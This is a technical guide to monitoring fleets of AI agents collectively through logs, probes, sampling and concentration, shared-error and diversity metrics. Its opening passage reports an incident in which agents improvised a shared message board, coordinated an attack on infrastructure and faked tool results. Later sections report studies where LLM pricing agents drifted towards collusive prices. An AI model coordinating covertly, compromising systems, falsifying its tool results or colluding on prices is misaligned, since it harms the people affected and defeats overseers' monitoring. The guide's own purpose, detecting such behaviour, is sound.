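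Staff noticed one of the aggregate signs, the server load, as it happened, a week before the attack. But load is ambiguous, since a faulty script can also bring down a server. The number of agents writing to the repository would have been a more specific sign, because agents that only install packages have no reason to leave notes for one another. About two days before the attack, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the main July board within three hours of its first message.

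However, Wijk and colleagues worked out those numbers in August, and neither report describes anyone counting in July. Many sandboxes also shared one repository login until the rebuild, so a log that identified users by login would have shown their combined activity as a single user's.

OpenAI also found that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents given these tasks had a shared reason to look for help. OpenAI calculated this in hindsight and doesn't say how early the pattern appeared, so it may not have been visible in time. Detecting it would have required the task field and a list of the tasks that at least one model had solved.

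Nobody has shown that a collective metric would have stopped the attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that monitoring mainly covers individual agents' reasoning and actions, and the independent investigators did not check the claim. An earlier alert also might not have helped, because responders found the message board in June and the run continued.

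The incident shows that a fleet's real interaction network can differ completely from the designed one. How often this happens in ordinary fleets is unknown. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so OpenAI's case isn't unique, but impossible tasks and reduced safeguards probably made it more likely. In a purchasing fleet, an unplanned link would more likely be mundane, such as a comments field in the supplier database that several agents have started using for notes.

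#### What the investigators had to rebuild

The agents' transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for example in a reply from a website. To check the method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The check also over-represented stretches of transcript with many known times.

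The investigators identified who wrote each message by searching the transcripts for the action that produced it. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action for 93 and a probable author for six more. An investigator can therefore sometimes identify authors without a dedicated author field, but it takes a lot of work. The whole investigation used about $400,000 worth of model access, and the AI agents that did most of the reading made errors that went unnoticed for some time.

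In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had faked tool results. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. This is a strong reason to keep a second record at the shared resource, because an agent that can tamper with its own tool calls may still leave an accurate trace in another system's log.

### Passive logs and probe queries

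Everything so far concerns passive logs, which record agents' normal work. A probe query is a fixed question that the company asks its agents at intervals to compare their answers over time. The researchers who imitated members of Congress used probes. Each Monday, the purchasing company could send every agent the same five quotes, with equal prices and delivery times, and ask which one it would accept.

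Since the quotes never change, a shift in the answers can't come from a stock shortage or a different mix of orders. Passive logs always contain such changes, and even good records of tasks and options don't show how an agent would have handled a choice that never came up. But only the logs show what the company actually bought and can reveal that two agents communicated.

Logs need no extra model calls, but the company has to store, protect and analyse them. Probes are easier to analyse because the answers are already comparable (the tests for this come later), but asking 100 agents 20 questions every week takes 2,000 extra calls. The company should put each question to a copy of the agent with its current memory, then delete the copy. If the real agent remembers the question, the probe may change its later behaviour, and if the answers reach the shared memory, the other agents may read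 them. A copy with an empty memory could miss some biases, because the agents in the naming game showed some only after particular histories.

A probe can easily miss behaviour that appears only in real work. OpenAI's agents usually found the message board after long, unsuccessful work on a task, and they were more likely to take part when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. A single question about suppliers involves neither long, unsuccessful work nor a shared repository, so it would not reveal this kind of behaviour.

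The software and instructions around the model matter too. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. Both set-ups were tests, so the result doesn't compare a probe with real work, but it suggests that a probe can overstate or understate misconduct unless it closely copies working conditions.

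Comparing the logs with the probe answers helps narrow down a cause. If A's share rises in the logs but the probe answers stay the same, the company should first check prices, stock and the mix of orders, then influences that the probes leave out. If the answers move towards A but the orders don't, a budget rule may be blocking a new preference, which could affect orders as soon as the rule changes.

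### Sampling

The company should keep the short records for every action if it can. If each record takes up one kilobyte, 10,000 agents that each take 200 actions a day produce only two gigabytes of records daily. Full prompts and outputs take up far more space, so a large operator may have to keep only a sample of them.

Sampling by agent, the obvious method, badly damages collective metrics because these often depend on pairs of agents. A random 10% sample of a 100-agent fleet contains ten agents, which form only 45 of the fleet's 4,950 pairs, or less than 1%. The sample also loses most of the exchanges between agents, since the company needs both the writer and the reader of each one.

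Sampling by task keeps every agent's record for a random selection of tasks. The company can still compare all the agents, but it may miss a problem confined to a few tasks. Sampling by time keeps everything that happens in randomly chosen hours. It preserves simultaneous errors and quick exchanges but breaks up the record of slow processes, such as a note spreading over several months. The hours should be random because many agents run on a schedule, and a sample taken at noon every day would never include the nightly orders.

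All three methods can miss the beginning of a rare behaviour. If OpenAI had been running 30,000 agents when the first 53 had posted on the new board, a random sample of 1,000 agents would have contained about two of them. A count of every agent that wrote to the repository would have included all 53.

Selecting records because they look suspicious can miss most of the relevant activity. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion, which covered roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack. It later searched for every ExploitGym agent whose transcript mentioned the message board, which yielded 1,196 transcripts. The agents in the combined set accounted for well over 95% of the messages on the board. The first search had also looked for the board, among other signs, so the difference doesn't show that one kind of search works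 better. The investigators discovered the gap in the first set by drawing random messages from the board and looking for their writers in the transcripts. An operator can test any selection of records the same way.

#### Keeping subgroups separate

The company must be able to split whatever results it samples by model version, role and any other grouping that might matter. Suppose half the fleet runs on an old model version and sends 40 of its 50 orders to supplier A and 10 to supplier B, while the other half runs on a new version and does the reverse. The fleet's orders are split evenly, even though each half depends heavily on one supplier. When the company moves all its agents to the new version, A's share drops from 50% to 20%. If the company had kept only the totals, it would see a sudden change with no explanation.

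A random sample can easily miss a small subgroup. If five of the 100 agents order medical supplies, a random sample of ten agents will probably include none of them. The company can avoid this by sampling each subgroup separately, at a higher rate for the small ones. It then has to record those rates so that it can weight the results when it calculates a total for the fleet.

The fleet's records also need to count the agents that did nothing unusual. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Those percentages don't show which model's agents were more likely to join, because OpenAI hasn't published how many agents it launched on each.

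### Privacy and retention

Prompts and messages can contain salaries, contract terms or customers' complaints. Even the short records reveal what each department buys. The company can replace agents' names with codes and store the key separately, but each agent must keep the same code over time, or nobody can tell whether the agent has changed.

Many metrics can be computed without storing the text. The company can instead record a keyed hash, a short code computed from a text and a secret key. Identical texts give identical codes, so an analyst can tell that two agents read the same note without seeing it. But changing a single word gives a completely different code, so hashes won't detect agents that pass on an idea in their own words. To measure how similar agents' texts are, the company has to keep the text for a while, or convert it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning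 before deleting it. These numbers may still reveal something about the text, so they need protection too.

Separate subgroups create a privacy problem, since a chart for a group of two agents exposes both. The company can omit very small groups from the reports most staff see while keeping them separate in the underlying records.

The slower the change a company wants to detect, the longer it needs to keep its data. The purchasing fleet took six months to move to supplier A. If the company had deleted its records after 30 days, it would have lost the first month, its baseline. The company could reasonably delete full texts after a few weeks, keep the short records for a little over a year so that it can compare the same season in two years, and keep weekly totals for each subgroup longer. Laws and contracts may require earlier deletion, so the company should settle the limits before it starts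 recording.

An alarm should suspend routine deletion, and staff should copy any shared resource involved before they repair it. When OpenAI switched to a rebuilt repository on 6 July, the earlier messages disappeared from the live service. OpenAI says it had preserved the old storage, and its timeline includes messages from May and June, but the independent investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch.

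## Measuring concentration and shared errors

The company's short records are enough to count how many orders each supplier received and how many agents made mistakes on the same day. Collective metrics are easiest to build from counts, because nobody has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

### Concentration of choices

Let $p_k$ be the share of orders that go to supplier k. The top share is the largest of these. It's easy to explain to a manager, but it doesn't change when orders move between the smaller suppliers. Two other measures use all the shares:

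$$\mathrm{HHI} = \sum_k p_k^2, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares. With shares as fractions, it equals the probability that two random draws from the orders give the same supplier. Competition authorities use the index to judge how concentrated a market is, usually with shares in per cent, so that an index of 0.40 becomes 4,000. H is Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict which supplier will get the next order. As orders concentrate, the index rises and entropy falls.

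The HHI and entropy are both easier to interpret as an effective number, which is the number of equally common suppliers that would give the same value. This is 1/HHI for the index and $e^H$ for entropy.

| Shares of the five suppliers | HHI | Effective number (1/HHI) | Effective number by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20% | 0.20 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10% | 0.40 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
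| 80, 5, 5, 5, 5% | 0.65 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

In the middle row, supplier A adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the index and the other four add 0.01 each, for a total of 0.40. For entropy, A adds 0.31 and the other four add 0.23 each, for a total of 1.23, and $e^{1.23}$ is about 3.4.

The two effective numbers differ because the index squares each share, which gives small shares very little weight. The four small suppliers get 40% of the orders but account for only a tenth of the index, compared with three quarters of the entropy. If the same 40% went to 40 suppliers with 1% each, the effective number from the index would rise only from 2.5 to 2.7, while the one from entropy would rise from 3.4 to 8.6. The index is therefore better for judging how exposed the company is to its main supplier, and entropy for noticing that rarely used suppliers are disappearing.

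Both measures make a small sample look more concentrated than it should. Even if agents choose evenly among five suppliers, ten orders will rarely come out as two for each. With n independent orders, the average value of the index is

$$\mathrm{HHI} + \frac{1-\mathrm{HHI}}{n},$$

where HHI is the true value. For ten orders from evenly used suppliers that gives 0.28, or about 3.6 effective suppliers instead of five. For 100 orders it gives 0.208, or 4.8. A department with ten orders will therefore usually look more concentrated than the whole fleet, even if its agents choose in exactly the same way.

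The company can remove this bias from the index by counting only pairs of distinct orders. If supplier k received $n_k$ of the n orders, the corrected index is $\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)/[n(n-1)]$. If each agent places many orders and tends to reuse the same supplier, the company should count only pairs from different agents. Otherwise, repeat orders from a few agents will make the fleet look concentrated. Entropy has no equally simple correction, so it is easiest to compare samples of the same size.

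### When one option is simply best

A high index may only mean that A is the best supplier, or the only one available. Monitors can check this by calculating how many orders A would have received if the agents had responded to the available options as they did before.

Availability alone can raise the index considerably. Suppose that on 40 of 100 orders only A has stock, and that on the other 60 the agents choose evenly among all five suppliers. A gets 52 orders and the others 12 each, so the index is 0.33 and the effective number is about three. If the company computes the index only for the 60 orders with a real choice, it gets 0.20, because the agents don't favour A.

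To account for price and quality, the company can fit a choice model to the baseline month. A common one, the conditional logit model, gives the probability of choosing supplier k as

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\beta \cdot x_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{\beta \cdot x_j}},$$

where the sum runs over the suppliers available for that order. The list $x_k$ holds supplier k's price, delivery time and record of late deliveries, and β holds the weight of each. The company estimates β from the first month, applies it to the options on each order six months later, and adds up the probabilities for A. Suppose this predicts 55 orders for A and the agents placed 80. Better prices and delivery then account for the rise from 20 to 55, and the other 25 orders need another explanation.

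The company has to estimate the weights from the baseline month. If it estimated them again from the later orders, the weights would reflect the agents' new behaviour, and the model would leave little unexplained. The company should also include only reasons it would accept for choosing a supplier. Adding each supplier's position in the search results might account for all 25 orders, but it could hide a preference for the top of the list, which is the sort of problem the company wants to find. This method will miss any bias the agents already had in the baseline month, though the probe queries with equal quotes could reveal it.

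The unadjusted index is still worth keeping, because the company depends on A whether or not A deserved the orders.

### Estimating shared errors

To measure the correlation r between two agents' errors, the company lines up their records by day. If one agent is wrong on a fraction $e_1$ of days, the other on $e_2$ and both on $e_{12}$, then

$$r = \frac{e_{12}-e_1e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}.$$

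For two agents with the out-of-date price database, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are 5% and $e_{12}$ is 1.67%, which gives the correlation of about 0.3 mentioned earlier.

For a whole fleet, it's simpler to rearrange the variance formula than to average 4,950 pairs. If V is the variance of the daily number of wrong orders,

$$r \approx \frac{1}{N-1}\left[\frac{V}{Np(1-p)}-1\right].$$

If 100 agents average five wrong orders a day and V is 24, then r is about 0.04. A correlation that small would be nearly impossible to detect between two particular agents in a few months of records.

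Sixty days of records contain 6,000 orders, but if the database was out of date on nine of those days, the estimate depends mostly on nine events. The company should therefore treat days, not orders, as its sample when it works out how precise r is.

Measuring shared errors also requires a reliable way to tell which orders were wrong. A language model used as the judge can miss errors it shares with the models it grades. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own provider or family.

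#### Agreement beyond accuracy

When agents answer the same questions, two good ones will agree often simply because both are usually right. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a fraction $a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$ of questions. For two agents with 95% accuracy, that's 90.5%. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, is

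$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}.$$

The two agents with the faulty database are both right or both wrong 93.3% of the time, so kappa is 0.3. Kappa equals r whenever two agents are equally accurate.

This version of kappa doesn't distinguish two agents that choose the same wrong supplier from two that choose different wrong ones. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often they gave the same wrong answer. They used existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random, with equal probability, among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the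 corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. An operator that replaces an old model with two better ones from different companies may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the résumés, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the share would have been about 0.3%. Shared errors can't explain the whole gap, because some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job and even firms with perfect judgement would have rejected them.

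#### Hard questions or similar models?

The same problem affects the leaderboard results, because two unrelated models can both fail on a hard question. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed them with a model from educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers item } i \text{ correctly}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, and $a_i$ is how well the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers subtracted these probabilities from the actual results and measured the correlation in what was left. Once they included difficulty, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers, so the correction comes partly from the same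 group.

However, researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, they no longer seemed correlated, because the method treated every shared mistake as a sign of a hard question. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They concluded that some of the similarity in the Hugging Face data was real, since the models clustered by developer, but they couldn't tell whether any of it was real in the Helm data.

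A fleet that runs on one model has the same problem as the OpenAI-only sample. If the company judges how hard an order is by how many of its own agents get it wrong, it will blame every shared mistake on the difficulty of the order. It needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on those agents, such as the error rate of its human buyers or of agents on unrelated models.

Whether to adjust for difficulty depends on what the company wants to know. If 60 agents fail on the same day because the orders were hard, the company still has 60 failed orders, and the unadjusted correlation describes the risk of such simultaneous failures. The adjusted correlation helps the company decide whether buying a second model would reduce that risk.

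#### More recent measurements

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among agents that ran on the same model and answered 50 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama agents to 0.83 for Mistral agents. N agents with an average error correlation of r are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent agents, so ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the market wasn't clearly worse, but the nine extra agents brought no visible benefit.

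These correlations aren't adjusted for difficulty either, and neither are those in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on each question was its probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

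Much of this high correlation could come from how the error is defined, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answer 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither knows anything about the questions. If their answers instead vary randomly and independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happen, the correlation is still about 0.86. The models' correlation would be easier to interpret alongside the same calculation for human forecasters on the same questions.

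Giving agents different roles may do little to make them independent. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) tested three copies of one model, one told to act as a methodical solver, one as a sceptical verifier and one as a concise expert. Their answers to 100 maths problems had an average similarity of 0.89, where 1 means identical in meaning. Correct solutions to the same problem should look alike, though, so the score doesn't show how many mistakes the copies shared.

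### When agreement is a warning

When agents that check the same work run on the same or similar models, a shared flaw can make them all fail together. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organization Gradient Institute, calls this monoculture collapse and warns that it looks like successful cross-checking to the operator.

The explainer contains no experiment of its own and draws on a report that the institute published in mid-2025, when the institute considered the problem largely theoretical. Its main evidence is that, across more than 350 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This closely matches the study by Kim and colleagues, but there the 60% applied only to the 71 models on Helm.

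Suppose agents decide whether invoices are genuine. They all misjudge the same 1% of invoices, and each agent independently misjudges 4% of the rest. When three agents all agree, they are wrong about 1% of the time, but when 100 all agree, they are wrong about 37% of the time. On an ordinary invoice, about four of the 100 agents should dissent, so complete agreement is rare, and when it happens the invoice is quite likely to be one that they all misjudge.

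Large groups can agree simply because the work is easy. If most invoices were so simple that no agent ever misjudged them, 100 agents would agree all the time and nearly always be right. Whether agreement is suspicious depends on how much disagreement the company normally sees on similar work. Gradient Institute similarly recommends treating unanimity in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign.

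Agreement is good evidence when the agents run on different models, use different sources and answer before they see one another's answers. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, six agents exchanged answers over five rounds, and 11.8% of their claims were false or unsupported. The rate fell to 7.2% with a defence that checked claims against outside sources, adjusted how much agents trusted one another and isolated unreliable ones. Operators can at least have each agent record its answer before the exchange begins, so they know how many agents reached the conclusion separately.

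The best guide is how often unanimous answers have turned out to be wrong. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) offers a simple way to count these errors. Four language models answered yes-or-no questions about ten features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 items. The analysis then separated features the models wrongly attributed to a script from features they missed. For invoices, the company would separate fakes that every agent accepted from genuine invoices that every agent rejected, because the two errors cost it different amounts. To find them, it has to check a random sample of unanimous decisions by some other method, since nobody normally reviews a decision when all the agents agree.

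### Outcomes with an outside benchmark

Agreement metrics can't show whether a group's behaviour is harmful. If four sellers' agents all charge the same price, competition may have pushed the price as low as it can go, or the agents may all be keeping it high. Distinguishing the two requires a benchmark that doesn't come from the agents.

For pricing agents, researchers use the profit-gain index, which Calvano and colleagues applied to simpler learning algorithms in 2020:

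$$\Delta = \frac{\text{observed profit}-\text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit}-\text{competitive profit}}.$$

Competitive profit is what sellers earn in a one-round equilibrium, where each sets its best price given the others' prices. Monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set all the prices. The index is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, but didn't know how demand worked. The agents could communicate only through prices. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating.

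When the instructions stressed profit, the agents earned close to monopoly profits. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales, the index was still about 0.55. The researchers also replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Those agents then set higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, using the instructions that stressed profit. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. The index was therefore 4.90/11.46, or 0.43, which is lower than with GPT-4 but still far above the competitive level of 0.

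#### Different models in one market

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used a similar market with four sellers and each provider's cheapest model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Agents in the market | Profit-gain index | Average price |
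|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT result shows how the index can mislead on its own. These agents charged more than a monopolist would, and so many customers stopped buying that profits fell below the competitive level. That put the index below zero, which looks like fierce competition. Anyone who uses the index should therefore report prices alongside it.

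An average can also hide large differences between runs. In most of the Gemini markets, the agents earned close to monopoly profits, but in four of the 20 they stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The median across the 20 markets was 0.87, compared with an average of 0.72.

Mixing models is not a reliable remedy. The market with one of each model was close to competitive on average, but Gemini and Claude earned more together than either did in a single-model market. With only 20 runs per market, none of the differences between mixed markets and their single-model counterparts remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

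The details of the set-up matter a great deal. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level:

- Two agents with long-term goals raised prices by 22%.
- When one of the two had only short-term goals, the rise was 10%, and when one had less data about its rival, it was 7%.
- A larger and a smaller model together still raised prices by 21%.
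- Three sellers raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by only 3%.

By comparison, Lee's four Claude agents priced about 44% above the competitive level, so the number of sellers alone doesn't determine whether prices stay high.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the way a company deploys a model can determine whether prices stay high. In a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer, agents kept prices high if they set a price each round and saw the full history, including their rival's prices. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results, and revised their pricing every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. Further tests used a market with less extreme competition, where hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history had the largest effects of any single change tested. Each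 test had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the effect sizes are uncertain. Still, an auditor who checks only the model and the prompt could miss what keeps prices high.

#### Using the index outside a simulation

All these results come from simulations in which the researchers chose costs and demand, so they could calculate both benchmarks exactly. A real company has to estimate the benchmarks, and the index is sensitive to mistakes in them. If observed profit is 100 and the company estimates competitive profit at 80 and monopoly profit at 120, the index is 0.5. If competitive profit is actually 90, the index should be 0.33.

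A seller usually can't see its rivals' profits either. A marketplace or competition authority may be able to collect them, but a single operator's best option is often to run its pricing agents in a simulated market, with the same memory and data they have in deployment, and compute the index there.

The benchmark is simpler for purchasing agents. For each order, the company can subtract the cheapest acceptable quote available at the time from the price it paid. If the fleet moves to supplier A and this difference stays near zero, the agents are still getting good prices. If it grows with A's share, the company is paying more because the agents prefer A.

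## Measuring diversity in what agents write and do

Counting works for suppliers because two orders from A are the same choice. But the purchasing agents also write emails to suppliers and notes to one another, and hardly any two of those match word for word. If 100 agents each emailed a supplier to ask for a discount, the company would count 100 different emails, even if they all used the same argument. To measure how diverse the texts are, the company first needs a number for how similar two texts are.

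### Turning text into distances

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A neural network is trained to produce these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One common model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, produces 3,072 numbers for each text. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

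The mean pairwise distance, D, is the average of 1 minus the similarity over all pairs of texts. Another measure is the average distance from the group's centre, which is the mean of the texts' embedding vectors. This distance is 1 − φ, where φ is the average similarity between the texts and the centre.

These sound like two different measurements, but they contain the same information. If every arrow has length 1, φ is simply the length of the average arrow. Its square is the average of all n² similarities among n texts, including each text's similarity of 1 with itself. Therefore

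$$\phi^2 = 1 - \frac{n-1}{n}D.$$

For a fixed number of texts, the two measures always rank groups in the same order, so the company needs only one. Mean pairwise distance (D) is the better choice because it doesn't change systematically with the number of texts. When D = 0.3, the distance from the centre is 0.13 for five texts and 0.16 for 1,000, so a small department would look more uniform than the fleet even if both had the same D.

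Neither measure shows how many different things the agents are saying. Suppose there are four emails, A, A, B and B, and A and B have nothing in common. Two of the six possible pairs have distance 0 and four have distance 1, so the mean distance is 0.67. Four different emails also have a mean distance of 0.67 if every pair has a similarity of one third.

### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in 2022, distinguishes these cases. The analyst puts all the similarities into an n × n table, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of this table, $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_n$, add up to 1. Roughly, each one is the share of the collection that lies along one independent direction of meaning. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

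$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

This is the entropy-based effective number from the previous section, calculated from eigenvalues instead of suppliers' shares. The two formulas would give the same answer if every pair of texts were either identical or completely unlike.

For the two identical pairs, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the entropy is ln 2 and the score is 2. If instead all four emails have a similarity of 0.9 with one another, one eigenvalue is (1 + 3 × 0.9)/4 = 0.925 and the other three are (1 − 0.9)/4 = 0.025. The entropy is then 0.072 + 3 × 0.092 = 0.349, and the score is $e^{0.349}$, or about 1.4.

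| Four emails | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs with nothing in common | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Similarity of one third between all | 0.67 | 3.5 |
| Similarity of 0.9 between all | 0.10 | 1.4 |

The same method works for actions. The company can count how often an agent used each tool on an order and treat the counts as an arrow. An agent that searched, compared quotes and ordered has a similarity of 0.82 with one that only searched and ordered. These counts ignore the sequence of steps, but counting pairs of consecutive steps would capture some of it.

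Embeddings represent general meaning, so they can miss an important detail. Two emails that differ only in which supplier they name will probably get almost the same embedding. To detect that difference, the company should keep counting orders.

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores match what people mean by diversity. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, they showed five AI PhD students 100 pairs of sets of research proposals and asked which set in each pair had the more diverse ideas. The majority chose the set with the higher Vendi Score in 87% of cases, the set with the greater distance from the centre in 82%, and the set with the greater mean pairwise distance in 81%. The last two measures should agree for sets of equal size, so the one-point gap between them means little. The sets came from groups organised in quite different ways, so the test doesn't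 show that the scores would match people's judgement of a small change within one fleet.

### Conversations over 1,000 rounds

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, studied what happens when agents talk to one another for a long time without outside input. In each simulation, three copies of a model received a prompt saying that they existed in an infinite space without rules and could do whatever they wanted. The researchers ran three simulations of 1,000 rounds each for five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

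The agents' vocabulary kept growing. In the last 200 rounds they introduced 0.7 new words per 100, twice as many as random draws from each run's word frequencies would produce. The meaning of their text changed much less. The researchers made one embedding from the text of every ten rounds and compared it with the embedding of the first ten. Over the last 500 rounds, the distance from that first embedding averaged 0.19, with no clear upward trend.

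A plateau like that doesn't prove that the range of ideas shrank, since agents could keep moving between very different ideas while staying equally far from where they began. Kong and colleagues therefore also compared the first third of each run with the last. They repeatedly drew ten blocks of 16 tokens (words or parts of words) and calculated a normalised Vendi Score, which is the score divided by the number of texts. It fell from 0.716 to 0.696, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 0.003 to 0.038. This is a small drop, from about 7.2 effectively distinct blocks in ten to 7.0. A separate topic analysis, which used word counts instead of embeddings, found a clearer narrowing, from an effective number of 2.4 topics per ten rounds to 1.6.

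The difference between agents and people was much larger. The researchers took six questions from Reddit, gave each to groups of agents running on four models, and compared equal amounts of text from the agents and the Reddit users. In sets of twenty 100-token chunks, the normalised Vendi Score was 0.562 for people and 0.249 for agents, equivalent to about 11 distinct chunks for people and five for agents. More people than agents took part in each discussion, and adjusting for this reduced the gap from 0.31 to 0.23, although the adjusted figure is uncertain because there were only six questions.

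A fleet may therefore have little variety from its first day, and a monitor that only detects change would not flag this.

### Groups that write research proposals

While Kong and colleagues followed the course of single conversations, Chen and colleagues examined whether separate conversations lead to different proposals. They analysed over 10,000 research proposals on 20 machine-learning topics, most of them written by groups of three agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each group discussed a topic for several rounds and then wrote one proposal. In most set-ups, 50 separate groups worked on each topic, and the Vendi Score measured how much their proposals differed.

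Hierarchy affected the score, which across all topics was 8.1 for groups of agents playing first-year PhD students, 6.9 for groups with a senior leader and 4.6 for groups of experts from different fields. In about 61% of the leader-led sessions, agents opened with phrases such as "Building on", and they openly disagreed in fewer than 1%. Seniority alone didn't cause this, since when agents talked as equals, those playing senior researchers produced slightly more diverse proposals than those playing juniors.

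However, the effect of hierarchy is hard to separate from the effect of the amount of discussion. In a sample of sessions, the agents under a leader wrote about 340 words in total, compared with about 1,200 in the student groups.

The paper recommends letting agents write down their first ideas before they see anyone else's, but its results only partly support this. Sessions that began this way started with the most diverse ideas, but their finished proposals varied less across sessions than those from groups in which every agent could always read the whole conversation. For groups of senior researchers, the average diversity score within a topic was 2.67 with blind writing and 3.13 without it, and blind writing scored lower in all 20 topics. For student groups, the difference was close to zero. GPT-5.1 groups scored 2.53 with blind writing and 2.82 with full visibility, both well above the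 1.66 for a standard discussion.

### Attempts to restore diversity

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, including changing the prompts, removing the agents' long-term memory, varying the number of agents, mixing models and injecting random material every 30 rounds. In one prompt, they told agents to treat everything in their memory as a list of forbidden topics. Some changes helped individual models, but none reliably produced a wider range of coherent ideas.

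Measuring vocabulary alone would have made one of the failures look like a success. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Raising it from 0 to 2 multiplied the vocabulary of Phi-4 agents by about 36 and that of GPT-4-mini agents by about 21. But the distance between separate Phi-4 runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02, and the distance from the start of a run fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The agents were producing fragments of words and code in several languages, and the embedding model apparently placed one kind of gibberish close to another. More randomness doesn't always reduce diversity, since moderate temperatures generally gave the most movement within a run.

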